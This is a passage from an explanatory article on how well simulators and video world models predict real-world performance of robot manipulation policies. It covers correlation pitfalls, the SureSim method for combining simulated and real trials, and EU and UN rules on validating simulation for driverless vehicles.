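The researchers built six such scenes at two universities, with tasks such as putting food in a bowl, stacking blocks and moving a cup onto a cutting board. They used a single Franka arm in DROID, a standard setup that many laboratories share. They tested vision-language-action models from one family, including π0 and its successor π0.5. Each policy made 50 attempts per scene in simulation and 20 in reality, with partial credit for steps such as reaching or lifting the object.

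The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. The researchers also tested the same policies on LIBERO, a popular benchmark with hand-built scenes. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. LIBERO therefore could not separate them, much like the walking task in the virtual stage.

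### Training the policies for the simulator

Before testing these policies in the simulator, the researchers fine-tuned them, meaning they briefly continued the training on new data. They used about 350 demonstrations recorded in 15 simulated scenes, mixed with the original real data so that a tenth of the examples were simulated. None of these scenes or their objects appeared in the test. Without fine-tuning, the simulated scores did not agree well enough with the real ones to rank the policies accurately.

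Ranawaka and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared PolaRiS with their own system, SimFoundry. They used unmodified policies in both and measured an average correlation more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS than for SimFoundry, which puts PolaRiS at about 0.32 or less. This comparison comes from a rival group and omits a step that PolaRiS depends on, but it is the relevant one for users who want to test exactly the policy they plan to install.

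An experiment in *PolaRiS* suggests why fine-tuning helps. The researchers connected a real robot to the simulator so that they could simulate the camera images and the arm's motion separately. Performance did not drop when the policy received real images and the arm followed the simulated motion. It dropped by about 25 per cent across three tasks when the images were simulated and the arm moved as in reality. Small differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects apparently caused the drop, and fine-tuning trained the policy to ignore them.

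The Atlas teams had almost the opposite experience. Their main difficulties were friction, joint errors and an inaccurate model of the robot's body. The tasks largely explain the difference. A fixed electric arm moving light, rigid objects doesn't have to balance, and PolaRiS sends it target joint positions, which the researchers found easier to simulate accurately than speeds. The experiment also used only one policy, and it doesn't show that physics would matter as little for cloth, tight-fitting parts or a walking robot.

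### Comparing three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulated benchmarks with the same real-world tests. VLA-Arena uses the MuJoCo physics engine, SIMPLER uses SAPIEN, and REALM runs in Isaac Sim with more realistic images. The researchers tested five policies: three from the π family and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T. The robot performed nine tabletop tasks, including picking up objects, rotating them and opening things. For each task, the researchers changed one of four conditions: the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled.

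The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking of the five policies and their ranking on real robots. SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

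REALM has the best average, but a ranking of only five policies is weak evidence. If simulated and real rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.70 or higher would occur 12 per cent of the time. Errors in the real results may also explain some of REALM's ranking mistakes. Its average MMRV is 0.030, or three percentage points of real success, while the standard error of each real score could be as high as seven points, because each score rests on about 45 attempts. SIMPLER's mistakes are harder to explain this way, because its MMRV reached 0.226 when the wording changed.

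The simulators were equally accurate at identifying the best policy. Each picked the real winner in two of the three conditions that they all cover. VLA-Arena and REALM ranked π0.5 first in all three. A developer who assumed that π0.5 was best, based on its existing reputation on this type of robot, would have been right as often as any of the simulators.

The researchers also checked whether each simulator made policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. For each policy, they gave the least harmful change a value of 0 and the most harmful a value of 1, with the others in between:

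I = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate).

Suppose a policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time with altered lighting, 50 per cent with new wording, 40 per cent with a new layout and 20 per cent with a new object. The values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The averages for the five policies were:

| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object |
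|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on the real robot, but a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have spent time on layout instead. Comparing what hurts performance in simulation and on the real robot is useful even when the simulator ranks policies correctly, because developers learn what to improve.

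The researchers conclude that a simulator's realism largely determines how well it ranks policies. Their evidence is thin because the three simulators differ in physics, images and control, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber. This changed the success rates but not the order of the policies. Mismatched objects are therefore less likely to have caused the differences between simulators, but the researchers tested only one task, and the replacements all had similar shapes.

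The clearest measured improvement came from fine-tuning the policies on a small number of REALM demonstrations, which raised the average correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved MMRV to 0.015. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation by 0.1, so an average of 0.875 corresponds to about five such swaps across four rankings. Although the rankings became more accurate, some policies became worse at certain tasks, such as stacking a cube.

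Agreement was best with fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task. With 20, the simulator was worse at identifying which changes harmed the policies than it had been with no fine-tuning. The researchers think that the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks and relied too little on the instructions. *PolaRiS* also reports that correlation falls if fine-tuning continues for too long. A user with a new task would need some results from physical robots to know when to stop fine-tuning.

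### Good at one task, worse at another

If some policies are simply better overall, even a crude simulator could produce high correlations between simulated and real performance, just as capable teams may have done well at every stage of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Tasks that reverse the usual order of the policies are a better test, because the simulator has to reproduce each policy's particular strengths to rank them correctly.

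Ranawaka and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind. They found that GR00T N1.7 could outperform the others at precise grasping, such as putting a marker in a cup, while π0.5 was better at following instructions. They tested five general policies on four easier tasks without extra training, and three policies on three harder tasks after fine-tuning each on 50 real demonstrations per task. Fine-tuning was necessary because policies without it failed the harder tasks, and scores of zero for every policy would not have allowed a comparison.

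They also scored the separate steps of each task, which raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. In a long task, one difficult step can make every policy fail, and the overall success rate then doesn't show how well each policy did on the other steps.

### Simulation with a video model

The neural network that replaces the physics engine in *RoboWorld* is called a world model. It has no explicit description of mass or friction, and learns from video what the next images usually look like after a given robot movement. A test works as follows:

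1. The world model starts from real images taken by three cameras, two beside the robot and one on its wrist.
2. The policy receives these images and a written instruction, and returns a short series of joint speeds and gripper commands.
3. Ordinary software adds up the joint speeds to find the arm's new position, and calculates where the hand will be.
4. The world model generates the next images from the previous ones and the hand's movement. It begins with random noise and removes it in four stages.
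5. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movement. The cycle continues for 30 seconds of simulated time.
6. A general-purpose AI model, GPT-4o, looks at one frame per second and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 5.

The policy never receives a real image after the first step, so errors can accumulate. A slightly misshapen cup in one frame becomes the starting point for the next. A network trained only on real video is not prepared for this, because it has never had to continue from its own imperfect images. The researchers so trained it partly on images it had begun to generate itself. They mixed in examples based on real video so that it would not lose the connection between a movement and its result. Leaving out either kind of example made the generated wrist-camera video less realistic.

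The researchers compared eight policies' simulated scores with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard for which people at different laboratories test policies on real DROID robots. Across 4,186 generated attempts, the Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. The Spearman figure is about what would result if the two rankings differed only by one swap between neighbouring policies. Fisher's approximation gives it a confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.99, much narrower than the one for the correlation between the virtual stage and the Trials. The comparison took 100 hours of computing time on an H100, a graphics processor made for AI.

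The individual scores are less reliable than the ranking. In about 100 attempts that people also scored, GPT-4o's scores were on average one point out of five higher than the human scores. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Raising every policy's score by the same amount would not affect the correlation, but it would matter to anyone who needs to know whether a robot can do the job. Lenient scoring probably helps weak policies most, since an attempt that already deserves five points can't receive more.

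Most of the visible errors occurred when the robot touched something. Objects fell apart or changed into unrecognisable shapes. The scoring rules allow for this by awarding three points if the image breaks down at the moment of contact. A policy can therefore earn more than half the marks for reaching an object, with no evidence that it could have picked the object up. Using a simple success rate instead reduced the Pearson correlation from 0.989 to 0.901. Partial credit evidently helps rank policies, but a buyer would care more about the success rate.

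The researchers also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The correlation with the RoboArena leaderboard was still 0.970, and they suggest that this makes the method useful for testing robots before sending them to such places. But the leaderboard contains no results from spacecraft or mines. The correlation shows that policies ranked higher on the leaderboard also tended to do better in the edited scenes. It is unknown whether they would do better in a real mine, and a world model trained on ordinary DROID recordings has had little data from which to learn how dust, darkness or rubble affect a robot.

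### A smaller world model for each task

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a separate, much smaller world model for each task. One person could record the necessary data in about six hours by moving the robot and letting it interact with the objects. Each model compresses an image into a code, predicts the next code from the robot's movement, and turns that code back into an image. It can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on a single gaming graphics card.

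The researchers compared four kinds of policy on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. They ran each policy from the same 20 starting positions in the world model and on the real robot, so the test conditions matched more closely than they do on a leaderboard. Simulated and real scores had a strong positive correlation on every task. Policies tended to score slightly higher in the world model than on the real robot, except on the block-pushing task.

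The starting positions came from the range covered by the world model's training data, so the test shows how well the model works in familiar situations. A policy that moves objects somewhere unusual could expose errors that this test missed.

Other world models have done worse, so one model's success is little evidence about another. *PolaRiS* tested an open model called Ctrl-World, whose videos often showed made-up events when the robot touched objects. It ranked policies badly, with an MMRV of 0.22. People scored those videos, so an overgenerous AI judge did not cause the poor ranking.

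### How one weak policy inflates a correlation

The table compares the main tests. "Adapted" means that researchers trained the policies on data from the simulator before testing them in it.

| Test | Policies | Real results used for comparison | Reported agreement | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PolaRiS* | Four main policies | 20 attempts per policy in each of six scenes | Pearson 0.90 | Yes |
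| Ranawaka and colleagues | Five on four tasks, three on three tasks | Matching tasks | Pearson 0.91 | No |
| *A Practical Recipe*, REALM | Five | Five attempts per policy, task and condition | Spearman 0.70, then 0.88 | Second figure only |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight | RoboArena leaderboard | Pearson 0.99, Spearman 0.97 | No |
| Wang, Syed and colleagues | Four kinds, at several stages of training | 20 matching starts per task | Strong correlation on four tasks | No |

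With so few policies, a high Pearson correlation can easily arise by chance. If simulated and real scores are unrelated and follow a bell curve, three policies will produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. With four policies, under the same assumptions, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Fisher's approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.45 to almost 1 for a correlation of 0.9 among four policies.

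PolaRiS found correlations of at least 0.81 in all six scenes, which is reassuring, but it tested the same policies in each one. Adding scenes reduces the effect of lucky attempts and unusual rooms, but does much less to show that the simulator would rank a different set of policies correctly.

The policies' range of ability matters as much as their number. Here is an invented example with four good policies and one that hardly works.

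| Policy | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% |
| B | 64% | 60% |
| C | 68% | 72% |
| D | 72% | 64% |
| E | 6% | 6% |

Among the first four, the simulator is useless. Both the Pearson and Spearman correlations are exactly 0, and the policy that is best on the real robot comes third in simulation. Adding E changes the figures considerably:

| Measure | A to D | A to E |
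|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Spearman | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | 0.080 | 0.064 |

E is far below average in both settings, so it contributes 48 × 48 = 2,304 of the 2,880 in the numerator of Pearson's formula, or 80 per cent. Spearman's correlation rises less because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Even MMRV improves, since E adds a zero to the average. But adding E doesn't make the simulator any more useful for choosing among the policies that anyone would consider using.

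IHMC had a similar influence on the DARPA results, except that the team was unusually strong. Researchers can check for this problem in the same way, by removing the most extreme policy and recalculating the correlation. They could also report how often the simulator correctly ranks two policies whose real success rates are close, since developers usually face that choice when they compare a new version with the previous one.

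That check needs many more attempts on real robots. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation for four policies, based on 100 simulated and 20 real attempts in each set-up. As in PolaRiS, 20 real attempts are too few to tell similar policies apart.

### Several versions of one policy

The comparison by Wang, Syed and colleagues includes both finished policies and checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved partway through training. Each checkpoint adds a point to the graph but provides less evidence than a separate policy would, because checkpoints of one policy have the same design and learned from the same data.

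Checkpoints also tend to widen the range of scores. An early version may barely be able to grasp a mug, while the final one usually succeeds, so a simulator only has to detect that training helped to rank them correctly. This test is useful because developers do need to choose between checkpoints, but it is easier than choosing between two finished policies from different laboratories. Separate correlations for finished policies and for the checkpoints of each policy would show how well the simulator does at both.

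### Agreement with something other than a robot

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically turns existing videos of robots into simulated scenes. Six policies attempted tasks in these scenes, and both an AI model and paid volunteers recruited online judged the results. The volunteers compared pairs of videos 8,749 times. The model and the volunteers ranked the six policies in the same order, a match that would happen by chance once in 720 times.

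This is good evidence that the AI model can replace human judges, but it provides little evidence about the simulator's accuracy, because the people and the AI model both judged simulated attempts. If unrealistic friction in the simulator made one policy drop everything, both would give that policy a lower score.

To compare simulation directly with reality, the researchers recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and tested three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and the third, Octo, failed in both. If exactly one of three policies fails in each setting, the same policy will fail in both a third of the time by chance. The researchers explain that accurately recreating the scenes from their source videos would be very difficult. That is a fair reason for doing so little real testing, but the ranking of the six policies remains almost unchecked.

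They also found that every policy they compared scored higher in SIMPLER's four scenes than in their own 70, although both sets recreate scenes from the same collection of real recordings. They suggest that SIMPLER overestimates performance because it has so few scenes. That may be true, but their own simulator could also be harder than reality, for example because its automatic reconstruction introduces faults. Only results from real robots in the same scenes could show which simulator is closer to reality.

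## From simulated results to a decision to deploy

DARPA needed only a ranking to choose which teams got robots, but a hospital or factory that installs a robot needs to know how often it will fail there, because even the best of several candidates may fail too often.

### A perfect ranking of inadequate robots

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to deliver medicines and requires at least 85 per cent of deliveries to succeed without help. It tests three robots in a simulator that overstates every success rate by 20 percentage points.

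| Robot | Success in simulation | Success in the hospital | Failures per 100 in simulation | Failures per 100 in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 10 | 30 |
| B | 85% | 65% | 15 | 35 |
| C | 78% | 58% | 22 | 42 |

The simulator scores perfectly on the usual measures, with Pearson and Spearman correlations of 1 and an MMRV of 0, but two robots pass in simulation and none passes in the hospital. Robot A fails three times as often as the simulator predicts. With the same 20-point drop in success rate, a better robot that succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated deliveries would fail 21 times as often as predicted.

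In practice, the hospital would not know the size of the error, which can also differ between robots and tasks. It would have to measure the error with real trials, and simulation can at best reduce how many it needs.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes SureSim, a method for combining simulated and physical trials. Testers draw situations at random from those the robot will meet and run the policy in a simulated copy of each. They then run the real robot in a few of these situations, also chosen at random. They use the average difference between the real and simulated results in those few situations to correct the results from all the simulated runs.

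In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the estimated real performance is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first term is the average of N simulated runs that have no real counterpart. The second is a correction computed from n pairs of runs, where Yᵢ is the real result and fᵢ is the simulated result.

Suppose robot A succeeds in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 40 paired trials, the real robot succeeds 29 times and the simulated one 37 times. The correction is (29 − 37)/40, or −20 points, so the combined estimate is 70 per cent. The real trials alone give a higher figure, 72.5 per cent, because the simulated robot did slightly better on these 40 deliveries than on the other 10,000, which suggests that the 40 were easier than average.

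The variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = σ²_f / N + σ²_d / n,

where σ²_f is the variance of the simulated results and σ²_d is the variance of the differences within pairs. More simulation shrinks only the first term. The second depends on the number of real trials and on how closely each simulated result matches its real counterpart.

An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the real robot never succeeded where the simulated one failed, eight of the 40 differences are −1 and the rest are 0, which gives a variance of 0.16. The standard error is then √(0.16/40), or 6.3 percentage points, and the interval runs from 58 to 82 per cent. The real trials alone give an interval of 59 to 86 per cent, which just includes the 85 per cent the hospital requires. In this example, adding simulation allows the hospital to rule out that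 rate.

This approximation can fail when there are few trials, so Badithela and colleagues use a stricter method based on betting. For every possible value of the true average, the method calculates the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value as each result arrives. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying the stake tenfold. The method discards every value for which the gambler succeeds, and the remaining values form a 90 per cent confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

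### What the method saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with two policies for a Franka arm that picked up objects and put them down. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a single photograph. For the extra runs, they used simulated objects from an existing library. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested how well it handled other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy, fine-tuned on seven objects.

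Each comparison used 60 paired results, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. For the tomato policy, each real result was the average of five attempts, so the 60 real results required 300 attempts.

| Test | Correlation within pairs | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
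| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, adding 700 simulated results reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken at least 75 results. Based on the variance formula, the interval would be expected to narrow by about a quarter, but it narrowed by only 14 per cent. Much of the difference is probably due to using an interval that is valid for small samples.

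The last row matters most for deployment. With the hardest starting position removed, π0 almost always succeeded, and the simulated results did not usefully predict when it would do slightly worse. The differences between paired simulated and real scores varied more than the real scores did, so adding the simulated results at full weight would have made the estimate less precise. The same may often be true of policies good enough to deploy, because they have few failures to predict.

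The guarantee also requires the paired and extra situations to come from the same population, and the experiment met this condition only approximately. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects. Adding the correction of 0.005 to the library average gives a combined estimate of about 0.78, which is lower than the average real score of 0.825. The library objects may have been harder. If so, the two figures describe different sets of objects, and the better figure to use is the one from the set that more closely resembles what the robot will handle.

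### What a correlation within pairs is worth

Testers can get more from a weak simulator by giving its results less weight. They multiply every simulated result by a number λ before calculating the average and the correction. With many simulated runs, the best choice is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, where ρ is the correlation within pairs and σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results. The variance then becomes

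Var(μ̂) = σ²_Y (1 − ρ²) / n.

An estimate from n real trials alone has a variance of σ²_Y/n, so n paired trials are as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones. The table applies this to 40 real trials. For comparison, the last column shows the result of giving simulation full weight, assuming that real and simulated results have equal variance.

| Correlation within pairs | Worth of 40 real trials, best weight | Worth of 40 real trials, full weight |
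|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 211 | 200 |

If the correlation between simulated and physical results is 0.5, adding simulations makes 40 physical trials as informative as at most about 53, however many simulations the testers run. If the correlation is 0.9, the 40 trials can be as informative as about 210, which could save weeks of work on a slow task.

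These figures are upper limits, because testers have to estimate the best weight from the same small set of pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a related weighted method using a second simulator in place of reality, which let them closely approximate the true average. The method's confidence intervals could become less reliable as they added simulated runs.

### Why a good ranking may save few trials

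SureSim needs the simulator to predict which attempts by a single policy will succeed. The studies of simulators that found correlations of 0.9 and above compared the average scores of several policies, and averages do not show which attempts succeeded. Those correlations therefore do not mean that 40 real trials are as informative as 210.

Even a perfect simulator can have a low correlation within pairs. Suppose a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time from half of its starting positions and 50 per cent of the time from the rest, both in simulation and in reality. Luck decides each attempt separately. The overall success rate is 70 per cent in both settings, and a simulator this accurate would rank any set of policies correctly. But if testers pair one real attempt with one simulated attempt from each position, the correlation is only

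ρ = variance of the success rates / variance of single results = 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19.

Averaging many simulated attempts from each position removes chance variation from the simulated results and raises the correlation to 0.44. Combining these averages with 40 real trials then gives an estimate as precise as 49 real trials alone. Real trials would be unnecessary if the simulator were known to be perfect, but the combined estimate doesn't assume this, so its gain in precision depends on how strongly the paired simulated and real results correlate.

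Badithela and colleagues averaged in this way, running the simulation from 20 points within a two-centimetre square for each real starting position. They also gave the policy the same random seed in both settings, since some policies start from random noise each time they choose a movement. They note that even repeated real attempts from one position can end differently because of small changes in lighting or object placement.

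### Failures too rare to observe

Robots that could injure people may need failure rates far below anything 40 trials can measure. If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Forty attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 7 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 300 flawless attempts, and below one in a thousand takes 3,000. One failure in n attempts raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The attempts also have to represent the conditions of use, and the software has to stay the same throughout, so strictly the count starts again after any update that could change the robot's behaviour.

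The amount of testing required becomes impractical for vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that vehicles meet this limit through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need almost three and a half years.

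Developers need simulation most for rare events, because it can create dangerous situations on demand without hurting anyone. But they also have the fewest real results for these events to check the simulator against. Suppose a simulator gives a failure rate of one in 100,000 when the true rate is one in 1,000. The robot would still have a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 real trials without failing, which would seem to confirm the simulator's estimate even though it was wrong by a factor of 100.

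Using SureSim's formula to combine the real and simulated trials does not solve this. If neither robot fails in 300 paired trials, every difference is zero, so the simple formula for the correction gives a standard error of zero. The true rate of real failures that the simulator misses could still be as high as 1 per cent.

Developers can make more progress by splitting the risk in two:

failure rate = Σ (how often each situation occurs × chance of failure in that situation).

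Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a vehicle once every 10,000 hours. If the vehicle avoids a dummy pedestrian in 300 staged trials, its chance of failing in that situation is probably below 1 per cent, so it would probably have fewer than one such collision in a million hours. Showing this through ordinary driving would take three million hours. Simulation can then vary the pedestrian's speed, the light and the road surface far more than a test track allows.

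The calculation is only as accurate as the list of situations and the estimates of how often they occur. It also assumes that the staged trials resemble real encounters. The Atlas teams had trouble with worn hand tendons, crowd noise and a failing hip. Their simulator did not include these conditions, so more simulations would not have revealed the problems.

### How the EU checks a virtual test

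The European regulation combines simulation with other evidence. Approval authorities examine the manufacturer's safety argument and safety management system, and they run physical tests of the most relevant traffic scenarios. The manufacturer must also report on the vehicles after they enter service. The regulation sets separate requirements for any simulator or chain of simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to validate its driving system.

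In outline, the manufacturer has to:

1. State what the simulation is for, list its assumptions and limits, and justify the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results.
2. Check the code and estimate numerical errors. It must also search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic.
3. Vary the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the results most.
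4. Compare simulated and real measurements, such as detection rates, speeds or the moment braking begins, across as much of the intended operating conditions as possible.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the settings and the design of the model, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

The manufacturer puts this evidence in a simulation handbook and stores every software version that produced data for approval. It also has to explain why it trusts the skills of the people who validate and use the simulation. The authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests of the complete simulation system. A similar process might have caught Gazebo's false acceleration readings before they disrupted the University of Washington's robot in 2013.

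The regulation sets no minimum correlation or maximum error. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and has to defend it. This is reasonable, because a simulation of braking distance and a simulation of how a camera detects a cyclist need different kinds of accuracy. But the result then depends heavily on how willing and able the authority is to challenge the manufacturer's choice.

The physical tests cover specific behaviour, such as avoiding a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The lane-keeping test must last at least five minutes. None of these tests could show that a vehicle meets the limit of one death per ten million hours. That limit is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven transport.

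Reporting after approval is therefore an important part of the evidence. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of serious collisions without delay and show in an annual report that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. In effect, each year of driving is a test of the earlier simulations, but people on the road bear the risk if the simulations were wrong.

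The EU has limited that exposure by capping registrations of most driverless vehicles at 1,500 per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March 2026, prepares to lift the cap for vehicles that park themselves. It limits these vehicles to 30 km/h and adds physical tests, such as ones with a small object placed behind a bend or on a ramp, but leaves the requirements for simulation unchanged.

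### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual tools are credible and support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities may also demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

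A late amendment, recorded in *ADS* (2026) on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. This addresses a common misuse of simulators, which is checking them in one set of conditions and then relying on them in another.

The forum approved the rules in two legal forms, and neither was automatically binding by early December 2026. One is a UN Regulation. Countries in a 1958 agreement use these regulations to approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* said January 2027, which fits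 the treaty notice.

The other form is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, states that each country is expected to begin adopting such rules into its own law. A country that concludes it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

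The UN rules take a similar approach to the EU regulation. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This approach can cover far more situations than a track test, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Officials were still drafting GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), which is meant to make authorities' decisions more consistent.

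Regulators are also considering whether virtual tests could replace some physical ones in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the idea left several matters open, including levels of credibility, uncertainties, safety margins and the qualifications authorities would need. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver-assistance systems, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual testing.

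### Robots that walk and deliver

The driving rules do not cover humanoid robots and fit small delivery robots poorly. The UN's expert groups concluded that delivery robots might in future need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids.

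The approach used for cars is difficult to apply to humanoid robots because humanoids have to balance. Under the EU regulation, a driverless vehicle with a serious fault must slow down and stop in the safest possible place. A stationary car stays upright without power, but a humanoid may not. When the hydraulic pump on ViGIR's Atlas shut down at the Finals, the robot could no longer support itself.

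A simulation used to approve a humanoid would have to predict credibly how the robot falls, what it hits and whether it can protect people nearby. Developers could check some of these predictions by pushing a real robot held by a safety line, or by dropping it onto instrumented dummies. They would also have to define the conditions in which the robot may work, as car makers do with road types, weather and speed. That is harder in a home, where the floor, furniture and people change from day to day.
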